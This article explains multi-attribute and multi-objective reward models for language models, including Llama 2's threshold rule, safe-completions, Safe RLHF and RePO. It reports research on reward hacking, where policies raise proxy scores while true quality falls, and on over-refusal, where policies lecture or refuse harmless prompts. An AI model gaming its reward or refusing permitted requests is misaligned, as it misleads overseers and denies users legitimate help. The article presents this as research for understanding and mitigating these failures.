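# Multi-attribute and multi-objective reward models for language models

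## From one reward score to several

A reward model is a model trained to score responses to prompts as a substitute for human judgement. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer and people cannot grade every answer a language model produces during training. The language model being trained, which researchers call the policy, writes answers, and the reward model scores them. Training then changes the policy so that its answers score higher.

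Most reward models output one number per response. A multi-attribute (or multi-objective) reward model outputs several, one for each named dimension of quality, such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity or safety. A rule then combines these scores into the single number used for training. Because the scores are combined anyway, the benefit of producing them separately is less obvious than it seems.

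### Learning a score from comparisons

The best-known version of the standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs, each consisting of two responses and a label for the better one. To build the reward model, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's last layer, which picks the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number, and then trained the resulting model. This new output layer is called the head. It sits on top of the backbone, the rest of the model, which turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers called a feature vector.

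A label such as "A is better than B" contains no score, so the training needs an assumption that links the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scalar scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

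If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeler's choice. This loss is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1, and the correction to the model is larger in the second case.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so a score of 3 does not by itself mean that an answer is good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to define zero themselves, as the average score of the contractors' own answers. The labels are also noisy, as the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

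For the last step, Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy towards answers that score well. The quantity it maximises is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ the model from which training began. The second term is a penalty on drift: it deducts reward when the policy makes an answer far more likely than the starting model did. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far a policy has moved.

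Best-of-n sampling takes less compute because it uses a reward model without training the policy further. The policy generates n responses, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in their survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that the order of the scores matters more than their size in this method.

### What a preference label leaves out

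A preference pair is a relative label. Annotators can instead give absolute ratings, grading each response on a fixed scale, often with a separate grade for each attribute. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank responses, give each one an overall grade from 1 to 7, and answer yes-or-no questions about problems such as invented facts and harmful advice, but they trained the reward model only on the rankings.

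Many preference datasets begin as ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset with grades from 1 to 5 for each response's instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, plus an overall score. Developers then convert the grades into pairs. A pair with grades of 1 and 5 receives the same label as a pair with grades of 2 and 3, although the first two responses differ greatly in quality and the second two are nearly even. The conversion also discards how good the responses were, since 1 against 2 looks the same as 4 against 5, and why one was preferred, since an answer that won on truthfulness and an answer that won on tone both become "chosen".

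The Bradley-Terry model can recover some information about how much better one response is than another when many people label similar pairs, because labelers disagree more often about close pairs. It cannot do so when a program converts each pair of grades into a single preference without noise.

However, good ratings are harder to collect than pairwise comparisons, because choosing the better of two answers is easier than grading one answer on five scales. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that human attribute ratings are hard to collect at scale and that ratings by language models are often of low quality. As a result, reward models trained on ratings often perform worse than those trained on large sets of pairs.

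### Vector rewards and weighted sums

To learn from ratings, the reward model needs one head per attribute. Write f for the feature vector that the backbone computes from the prompt and the response, and w₁ to wₖ for the weights of k linear heads. Head i predicts the score wᵢ·f, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Together the k predictions form a vector reward. Training minimises the squared distance between the predictions and the annotator's ratings:

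loss = (w₁·f − r₁)² + … + (wₖ·f − rₖ)²

Suppose an annotator gives 4 for helpfulness, 5 for correctness and 2 for verbosity, and the model predicts 3.5, 4 and 2. The loss is 0.25 + 1 + 0 = 1.25. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss fixes the level of each score, so a predicted 4 means roughly what the annotators meant by 4.

Neither best-of-n nor PPO can use a vector of rewards directly, so a scalarization rule reduces it to one number. The simplest rule is a weighted sum, s = λ₁r₁ + … + λₖrₖ, where a developer picks the weights λ. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes several recent training systems that add up different kinds of rewards, not just scores from attribute heads. Kimi k1.5, for instance, combines automatic checks of the answer, a learned reward model and a reward for length. The recurring difficulty is keeping one component from dominating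 the rest.

Advocates of splitting the reward into several scores say it should make the reward easier to interpret, easier to steer and harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues illustrate the first two claims with a response whose high score is due 40% to its helpfulness and 60% to its length. A developer who can see this knows that the reward model favours long answers, and can shift the weight to helpfulness alone. The claim about exploitation is newer and less tested. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy facing several attributes has to balance them, and cannot raise its total by pursuing helpfulness while neglecting verbosity.

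### Why a fixed weighted sum is still one score

There is a simple piece of algebra that all three claims have to reckon with. Put the heads into the weighted sum and collect terms:

s = λ₁(w₁·f) + … + λₖ(wₖ·f) = (λ₁w₁ + … + λₖwₖ)·f = w·f

The vector w in the last step is another set of head weights. For example, a backbone might have three features, a helpfulness head (2, 0, 1) and a brevity head (0, 1, −1), with each head weighted 0.5. A response with features (1, 2, 3) scores 5 for helpfulness and −1 for brevity, so the weighted sum is 2. The single head (1, 0.5, 0) scores the same response 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and it matches the weighted sum on every other response. If the heads also add constants, these merge into one constant, which doesn't affect comparisons between responses.

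A scalar reward model usually has a single linear head, which is one row of weights, whereas a language model has a whole matrix for choosing words. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting the internals of reward models, builds its tools around this fact. A fixed weighted sum of linear heads is also a single linear head. At scoring time, a scalar model could therefore give the same final scores as a multi-attribute model with linear heads, fixed weights and the same shared backbone.

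Any gain must come from somewhere else, and there are four candidates:

- The training labels. Ratings for correctness or verbosity contain information that preference pairs lack, and may lead training to a better w. If the backbone learns too, they also change the features.
- Weights that change with the prompt, which a small gating network can supply. Wang and colleagues call fixed weights "too rigid", since safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a harmful answer and hardly at all in a request for help with mathematics.
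- A non-linear combination, such as taking the lowest attribute score or setting a limit on harm. Scores of 5 and 1 have the same sum as 3 and 3, but a very different minimum.
- People who look at the parts. A developer may notice a bias towards length in the separate scores and correct it, even though the sum contains the same bias.

Multiple attribute scores remain mostly useful for steering even when they are combined in a weighted sum. Each setting of the weights gives a different scalar reward model, and the developer gets all of them from one round of reward-model training. The argument that multiple scores make the reward harder to exploit is weaker, because a fixed sum doesn't require balance among the attributes. With equal weights, a policy that loses one point on verbosity and gains two on helpfulness still gets a higher total. If attribute heads do make a reward model more robust,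 it is more likely because the extra labels improved what the model learned.

### Reward hacking and how researchers test for it

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it was meant to measure falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave it a first formal definition. A proxy reward, which training optimizes, and the true reward form a hackable pair if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

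Their example is a cleaning robot whose reward is a weighted sum over rooms. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy gives each room a weight of 1. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1), although its true value is lower (2.5 against 3). The proxy includes every room and records each one without error, so the wrong weights alone cause the misranking. For a multi-attribute reward, this means that perfect attribute scores would not rule out reward hacking.

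Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable under this definition only if one reward is constant or both rank every policy the same way. Nearly every proxy is therefore hackable in principle, but a developer can't use the definition to predict whether training will go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a more practical threshold. For a proxy that correlates with the true reward, it defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy, the policy before optimization.

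Measuring any of this requires access to the true reward, and human judgement is too expensive to collect at every step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the now-standard workaround of using a reward model, in their case one with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They had this gold reward model label 100,000 comparisons and used the labels to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

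Best-of-n is the most convenient way to run the test, because n sets the amount of optimization. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of that divergence, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it with a run up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores.

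Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise to find out how much additional data helps. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only about 11% when the number of comparisons increases from 30,000 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits the data almost as well, but returns diminish steeply in either case. This is some reason to look for richer labels instead of more pairs, although Aouad and colleagues did not test attribute ratings.

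One weakness of this method is that the gold reward is itself a reward model. If it shares a bias with the proxy, such as scoring long answers too highly, the policy can exploit that bias and both scores will rise.

### What RewardBench measures

Most published comparisons of reward models use a simpler test. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and the pair counts as correct if the chosen one scores higher. The result is the percentage of correct pairs, so guessing yields 50%. The items cover chat, hard chat (trick questions and near misses), safety and reasoning. Many of the reasoning pairs contrast working code with buggy code. Older preference test sets count at half weight, partly because they are noisy. Disagreement among annotators caps accuracy on some of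 them at 60 to 70%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. In most of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing yields 25%. Most of the prompts are new. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

Both benchmarks measure how accurately a reward model ranks existing answers. They do not test it on the outputs of a policy being trained to maximize its scores, so a gain on RewardBench is not evidence that the model resists reward hacking. Malik and colleagues found that their scores predict best-of-n results well, but that choosing the top-ranked reward model does not ensure a good policy after reinforcement learning. The policy's performance also depended on whether it and the reward model came from the same family of base models.

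Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that accuracy can be a weak guide because it counts every wrong ranking equally, whereas the effect of an error on training depends on which answers the policy is likely to write. A mistake about an answer that the policy almost never produces does little harm. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, by keeping the policy from settling on it. The metrics they built on this idea usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than accuracy did, though the correlation was still weak in some cases. In *R-Align* (2026), which tested reward models that write out their reasoning before a verdict, accuracy on the HelpSteer3 preference data clustered between 73% and 76%, and its correlation with the performance of the resulting policies was only 0.37.

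## Llama 2: separate reward models for helpfulness and safety

Refusing to answer is nearly always safe but rarely helpful, so a reward model has to judge refusals differently depending on the prompt. Researchers at Anthropic measured how hard this is for a reward model that outputs a single score.

### Conflicting labels

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) collected two sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a language model for help with tasks such as editing a document, and chose the better of two responses. For the harmlessness set, they tried to get the model to behave badly, such as by helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response.

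The researchers then trained reward models on mixtures of the two sets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other kind. This makes sense for a model trained only on helpfulness data, because it has learned to prefer the response that cooperates, even when the user is planning a robbery.

Training on a mixture mostly solved the problem, especially in large models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that a reward model trained on both sets may first classify the prompt and then score the response to match. A single score can therefore cover both qualities, although small models learn it less well. The conflict seems specific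 to this pair of qualities, because adding comparisons of summaries to the mixture did not reduce accuracy.

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness returned during reinforcement learning. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. Their data also contained little guidance on how to handle a harmful request well, because the crowdworkers had picked the worse response. Using more helpfulness prompts during training partly fixed the problem.

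### Two collections and two models

For Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters, Meta instead collected separate human preference data for helpfulness and safety. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and rated how much better their choice was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". They followed different guidelines for each attribute, and the safety guidelines focused on adversarial prompts. The two datasets totaled about 1.4 million comparisons.

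For safety, annotators also labeled whether each response was safe. Only the preferred response was safe in 18% of the pairs, both were safe in 47%, and neither was in 35%. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

Meta then trained two complete reward models, each with its own backbone. Both used the Bradley-Terry loss with a small change:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

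Here σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability, and m is a margin that grows with the annotator's stated strength of preference. The chosen response has to outscore the rejected one by more when the annotator called it significantly better, so training keeps some of the information that a plain preference label discards. The margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0%. An extra loss term based on the safe/unsafe labels helped the safety model more, raising the share of unsafe responses it caught at a cut-off of 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%.

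The final models had these accuracies on Meta's own test sets:

| Reward model | Helpfulness test set | Safety test set |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% |

Each model is best on its own test set, but the gap is much larger for helpfulness (7.0 points) than for safety (1.7 points). The averages are low because many pairs are close. On pairs where one response was rated "significantly better", the safety model reached 94.3% on the safety test set, against 89.9% for the helpfulness model. On the helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model reached 80.7% and the safety model 64.6%.

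Unlike Anthropic's models trained on only one kind of data, neither of Meta's models did worse than chance on the other's test set, probably because Meta mixed the data. The helpfulness model's training set included safety comparisons, and about 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. Meta argues that separate models make the learning task easier, because a single model would also have to tell adversarial prompts from harmless ones. That is plausible, but the accuracy comparison doesn't include a single model trained on both collections for both purposes, so it doesn't show how much training two models helped.

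### The threshold rule

PPO still needs one number per response. Meta used this rule, with both scores running from 0 to 1:

- If the prompt is flagged as a safety prompt, or the safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

Meta flagged prompts in its dataset that might elicit unsafe responses. On the safety test set, 89% of the responses the 0.15 threshold caught were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. After applying the rule, Meta put the selected score R through the logit function, log(R/(1 − R)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1, then standardized the results and subtracted the usual KL penalty.

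*Llama 2* gives helpfulness and safety reward scores for answers to a user who asks for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The answers come from versions of the model trained with different amounts of safety data. The last three columns below apply Meta's rule, with and without a flag on the prompt, and a plain average for comparison.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Rule, no flag | Rule, flag | Average |
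|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults about stupidity and weight | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Insults about age | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Refusal, then some mild jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with general advice on humour | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.68 |

If the prompt isn't flagged, the insults about weight fall below the threshold and score 0.05. The insults about age exceed it by 0.03, so they receive their helpfulness score of 0.66 and rank first. The refusal with general advice ranks first if the prompt is flagged. The average is highest for the response that declines the insults but still offers some jokes. The logit and the standardization don't change these rankings, because both preserve order.

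The rule uses only one of the two scores for each response. Its advantage over a weighted sum is that a very helpful answer cannot make up for a very low safety score. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, detailed criminal instructions that score 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety would get 0.79, while a refusal that scores 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety would get 0.35. Under Meta's rule, the instructions get 0.05 and the refusal gets at least 0.20. A single linear head on a shared backbone could reproduce a fixed weighted sum but not, in general, this rule.

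The switch also has drawbacks. If an answer to an unflagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9, raising its safety score from 0.149 to 0.150 lifts the reward from 0.149 to 0.9, so a tiny error by the safety model can change the reward greatly. Above the threshold, making a response to an unflagged prompt safer doesn't increase its reward. Because the threshold misses 45% of the unsafe test responses, the method relies heavily on flagging the right prompts.

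On flagged prompts, helpfulness does not add to the reward. Meta's examples include a question about the taste of "sex in a pan", which is a dessert. The version trained with the most safety data interpreted the question as being about sex and lectured the user, which scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. An answer that at least treated it as a food scored 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. If someone had flagged this prompt because of its wording, the rule would have given the lecture the higher reward.

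Meta found more false refusals as it added safety data. They remained rare on ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The average helpfulness score stayed level throughout, so that score alone would not have revealed the problem. These results concern the amount of safety data, and Meta did not test the switch against a weighted sum.

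### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1

With Llama 3, Meta replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that Meta found DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better. The DPO step needs no reward score, so it cannot switch between helpfulness and safety scores. The balance between the two depends instead on which pairs the developer includes and which response in each pair is marked as preferred.

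DeepSeek used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in the general-purpose part of its training (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 preference pairs. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also made sure that chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, to reduce any bias towards long answers. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, so it judges each response on its own.

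DeepSeek's helpfulness model scores only the final summary that the user sees, while its safety model also scores the reasoning before it. DeepSeek assigned every general query to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and this assignment determines which model supplies the reward. Unlike Meta, DeepSeek has no safety-score threshold that can override the assignment, so the safety model doesn't affect the reward when a query in the helpfulness dataset leads to a harmful answer.

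Splitting the reward did not remove the risk of reward hacking. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that more steps with them could lead to hacking. For mathematics, code and logic, it used automatic checks instead of learned reward models.

### Safe-completions: multiplying the scores

OpenAI dropped the switch for the safety training of GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, define the reward for a response to a safety-related prompt as a product:

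r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 if the response fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it is a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. It is high if the response does what the user asked or serves the user in another way, such as by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives.

A fully helpful set of bomb-making instructions (h = 1, s = 0) and a safe but useless reply (h = 0, s = 1) would each get a reward of 1 if the two scores were added, but each gets 0 when they are multiplied. With multiplication, a high score on one attribute can't make up for a zero on the other. A low score also reduces the benefit of improving the other score. Raising helpfulness by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward when s = 1, but only 0.01 when s = 0.1.

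The broad definition of helpfulness is essential because it lets a good refusal count as helpful and earn a high reward. If h counted only direct help, refusing to explain bomb-making would earn zero, the same as giving the instructions, and the policy would have no reason to prefer refusing.

Multiplying the two scores requires no threshold or flag to decide which one counts. As an illustration, applying this to Meta's scores for the comedy roast gives 0.03, 0.12, 0.44 and 0.39 in the order of the table, so the refusal with mild jokes scores highest. However, when neither score is near zero, a higher value of one can still make up for a lower value of the other. A borderline response with s = 0.5 and h = 1 gets 0.5, as does a fully compliant one with s = 1 and h = 0.5. A cost model, which sets a limit on harm, could reject the borderline response.

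Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, because a bare refusal scores 1, a response with concrete alternatives can score up to 3, and safe-completion training rewards offering alternatives.

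Ratings from human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy are better evidence. On prompts about illicit behaviour, the reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the rewards, because OpenAI also changed the example answers used before reinforcement learning. The new examples taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer within safety limits, and a refusal with alternatives. A weighted sum of the rewards, with the same examples and the same definition of helpfulness, might have done as well.

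Later work has also tried to make refusals more constructive. The academic method *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and safe alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

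## Safe RLHF: safety as a limit on cost

Llama 2's switch and OpenAI's product of scores both fix in advance how helpfulness trades against safety. A developer can instead set a limit on harm and let training find the trade-off. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University developed this approach in *Safe RLHF* (2023). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a policy with a reward model. Their method uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, and training maximises the reward while trying to keep the average cost below a limit.

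### Judging help and harm separately

If a user asks how to make methamphetamine, detailed instructions answer the question well but are very harmful. An annotator choosing between them and a refusal must decide whether helpfulness or harmlessness matters more, and annotators may disagree. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the same group, avoids this problem because it has annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

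Annotators first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They labeled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe response had to come above every unsafe one. The full dataset has 333,963 safety labels for about 100,000 different question-answer pairs, and 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe", which is unsurprising because the prompts come from red-teaming, where people try to provoke harmful answers.

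Dai and colleagues tested whether annotators disagree less when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. This advantage may not hold in general, because agreement in the full BeaverTails dataset was 62.4% for helpfulness and 60.9% for harmlessness, about the same as for the single preference. Annotators agreed 81.7% of the time on whether a response was safe at all.

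### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model, R, learns from the helpfulness comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model, C, is a second complete model, and a higher score means more harm. Its loss has two extra terms:

cost loss = −log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(sₐ·C(a)) − log σ(s_b·C(b))

Here a is the more harmful response and b is the less harmful one. The sign s is +1 for a response labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe.

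The first term only ranks the two responses, so a limit on cost would be meaningless if training used this term alone. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these terms as extra Bradley-Terry comparisons with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is 0.

For example, suppose an unsafe response has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1. The three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. If both costs rise by 3, the ranking term is still 0.05, but the safe response now has a cost of 2 when it should be negative. Its term rises to 2.13 and the total to 2.18.

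The cost model put 95.6% of test responses on the correct side of zero in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two.

### How the multiplier works

Ideally, every response the policy might write would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ b

E is the average over prompts x and the policy's responses y, and b is the limit. Safe RLHF set b to 0 in the first round and to −3 in the next two, which left a safety margin.

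To solve this problem, they used the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price on harm:

L = E[R(x, y)] − λ(E[C(x, y)] − b), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the price. Training adjusts the policy to increase L and adjusts λ to decrease it. When the average cost is above the limit, a higher λ decreases L, so λ rises. When the average is below the limit, λ falls. The update is

log λ(new) = log λ + α·λ·(average cost − b)

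where α sets the step size. Suppose λ starts at 1 and α is 0.04, as in the third round. If the average cost is 5 above the limit, λ rises to 1.22. If the average is still 2 above the limit at the next update, λ rises to 1.35. If it then drops to 3 below the limit, λ falls to 1.15.

The value of λ determines which responses training favours. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question has a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, while a cautious answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. With λ = 1, the detailed answer scores 4 − 3 = 1 and the cautious one scores 2 + 1 = 3, so training favours the cautious answer. With λ = 0.2, they score 3.4 and 2.2, so training favours the detailed one. The policy always trains on a weighted sum of reward and cost, but the weight is adjusted according to the average cost.

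### Three rounds with Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that often gave harmful answers. In each of three rounds, they collected new responses and judgements, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. From the second round, they also attacked the latest policy to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful. That share fell to 2.45% after the third round. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer the final model about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Alpaca-7B was a weak starting model, so these results are little evidence of how much the method would improve a modern assistant that already refuses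 most harmful requests.

The researchers also compared the method with a fixed weighted sum, R − νC, using seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge.

This result is somewhat surprising, because in theory a fixed weight should do equally well. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, analyse the same problem with the usual KL penalty. If at least one policy stays strictly below the limit, the best policy under the limit is also the best policy for R − λC at some fixed λ. A limit on average cost therefore helps a developer find the right weight, but it doesn't allow better outcomes than a weighted sum. Dai and colleagues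 may have missed the best weight; for example, they tested none between 2 and 5. Changing the weight during training may also help in practice, because the theory describes the ideal policy, not the one a limited PPO run finds.

### What an average allows

Suppose a policy answers two prompts, with costs of +3 and −3. The average is 0, so the policy meets a limit of 0 even though one response is unsafe. Lowering the limit to −3 doesn't solve the problem, because costs of +3 and −9 would still meet the new limit. Llama 2's threshold rule applies to each response separately.

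Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" and demonstrate it in training in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). Their starting model's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average did not make it safer. This makes sense, since λ falls whenever the average is below the limit, however many responses are unsafe.

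### Penalising each unsafe response

Peng and colleagues' solution, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. Costs of +3 and −3 become 3 and 0, with an average of 1.5, so the safe response no longer cancels out the unsafe one. The policy trains only on the helpfulness reward when a response is safe, and on both reward and cost when it is unsafe. The penalty λ increases whenever a batch contains an unsafe response and never decreases.

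The researchers prove that this problem is equivalent to requiring a cost of zero or less for every response, provided λ can grow without limit. The proof describes the ideal solution and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. In their experiments, they capped λ and estimated the penalty from batches of prompts. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so it is unlikely to rule out unsafe responses completely.

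The measured gains were still large:

| Starting model | Further training | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The last two columns are not directly comparable, because GPT-4 judged a different set of prompts, but in both columns RePO produced more safe responses than Safe RLHF. Its average reward was also higher for both starting models, so the extra safety did not reduce measured helpfulness.

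The Alpaca-7B results also show that models with similar average costs can differ in how often they give unsafe responses. The average cost was −12.5 after Safe RLHF and −13.9 after RePO, but 9.4% of responses were unsafe after Safe RLHF and 3.9% after RePO.

### Stronger guarantees for the average

A policy that meets the limit on its training prompts may exceed it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by holding back some of the prompts for a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains the policy under a stricter limit, which leaves room for sampling error. It then measures the policy's costs on the held-back prompts and calculates an upper bound on the true average:

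upper bound = sample average + t·s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test prompts, and t depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of the policy.

Suppose the limit is 0, the sample average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10. At 90% confidence, the upper bound is about −0.3 with 4,000 test prompts, so the policy passes. With 100 prompts, the bound is about 0.8, so the policy fails.

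The method guarantees that the probability of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most 10%, or whatever level the developer chooses. The guarantee assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. It also assumes that prompts after release resemble the test prompts, which is less realistic when users are looking for ways around the safeguards. Because the method limits only the average, it would still accept a policy whose responses have costs of +3 and −3 in equal numbers.

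In 30 trials with a small model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that exceeded the cost limit. A method with a true failure rate of 10% would have only a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials. In a test of five cost limits, with one run for each, HC-RLHF met all of them, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. In GPT-4's comparisons of the two methods on 100 test prompts, HC-RLHF beat Safe RLHF by 55% to 30% on helpfulness and 46% to 29% on harmlessness, with the rest tied.

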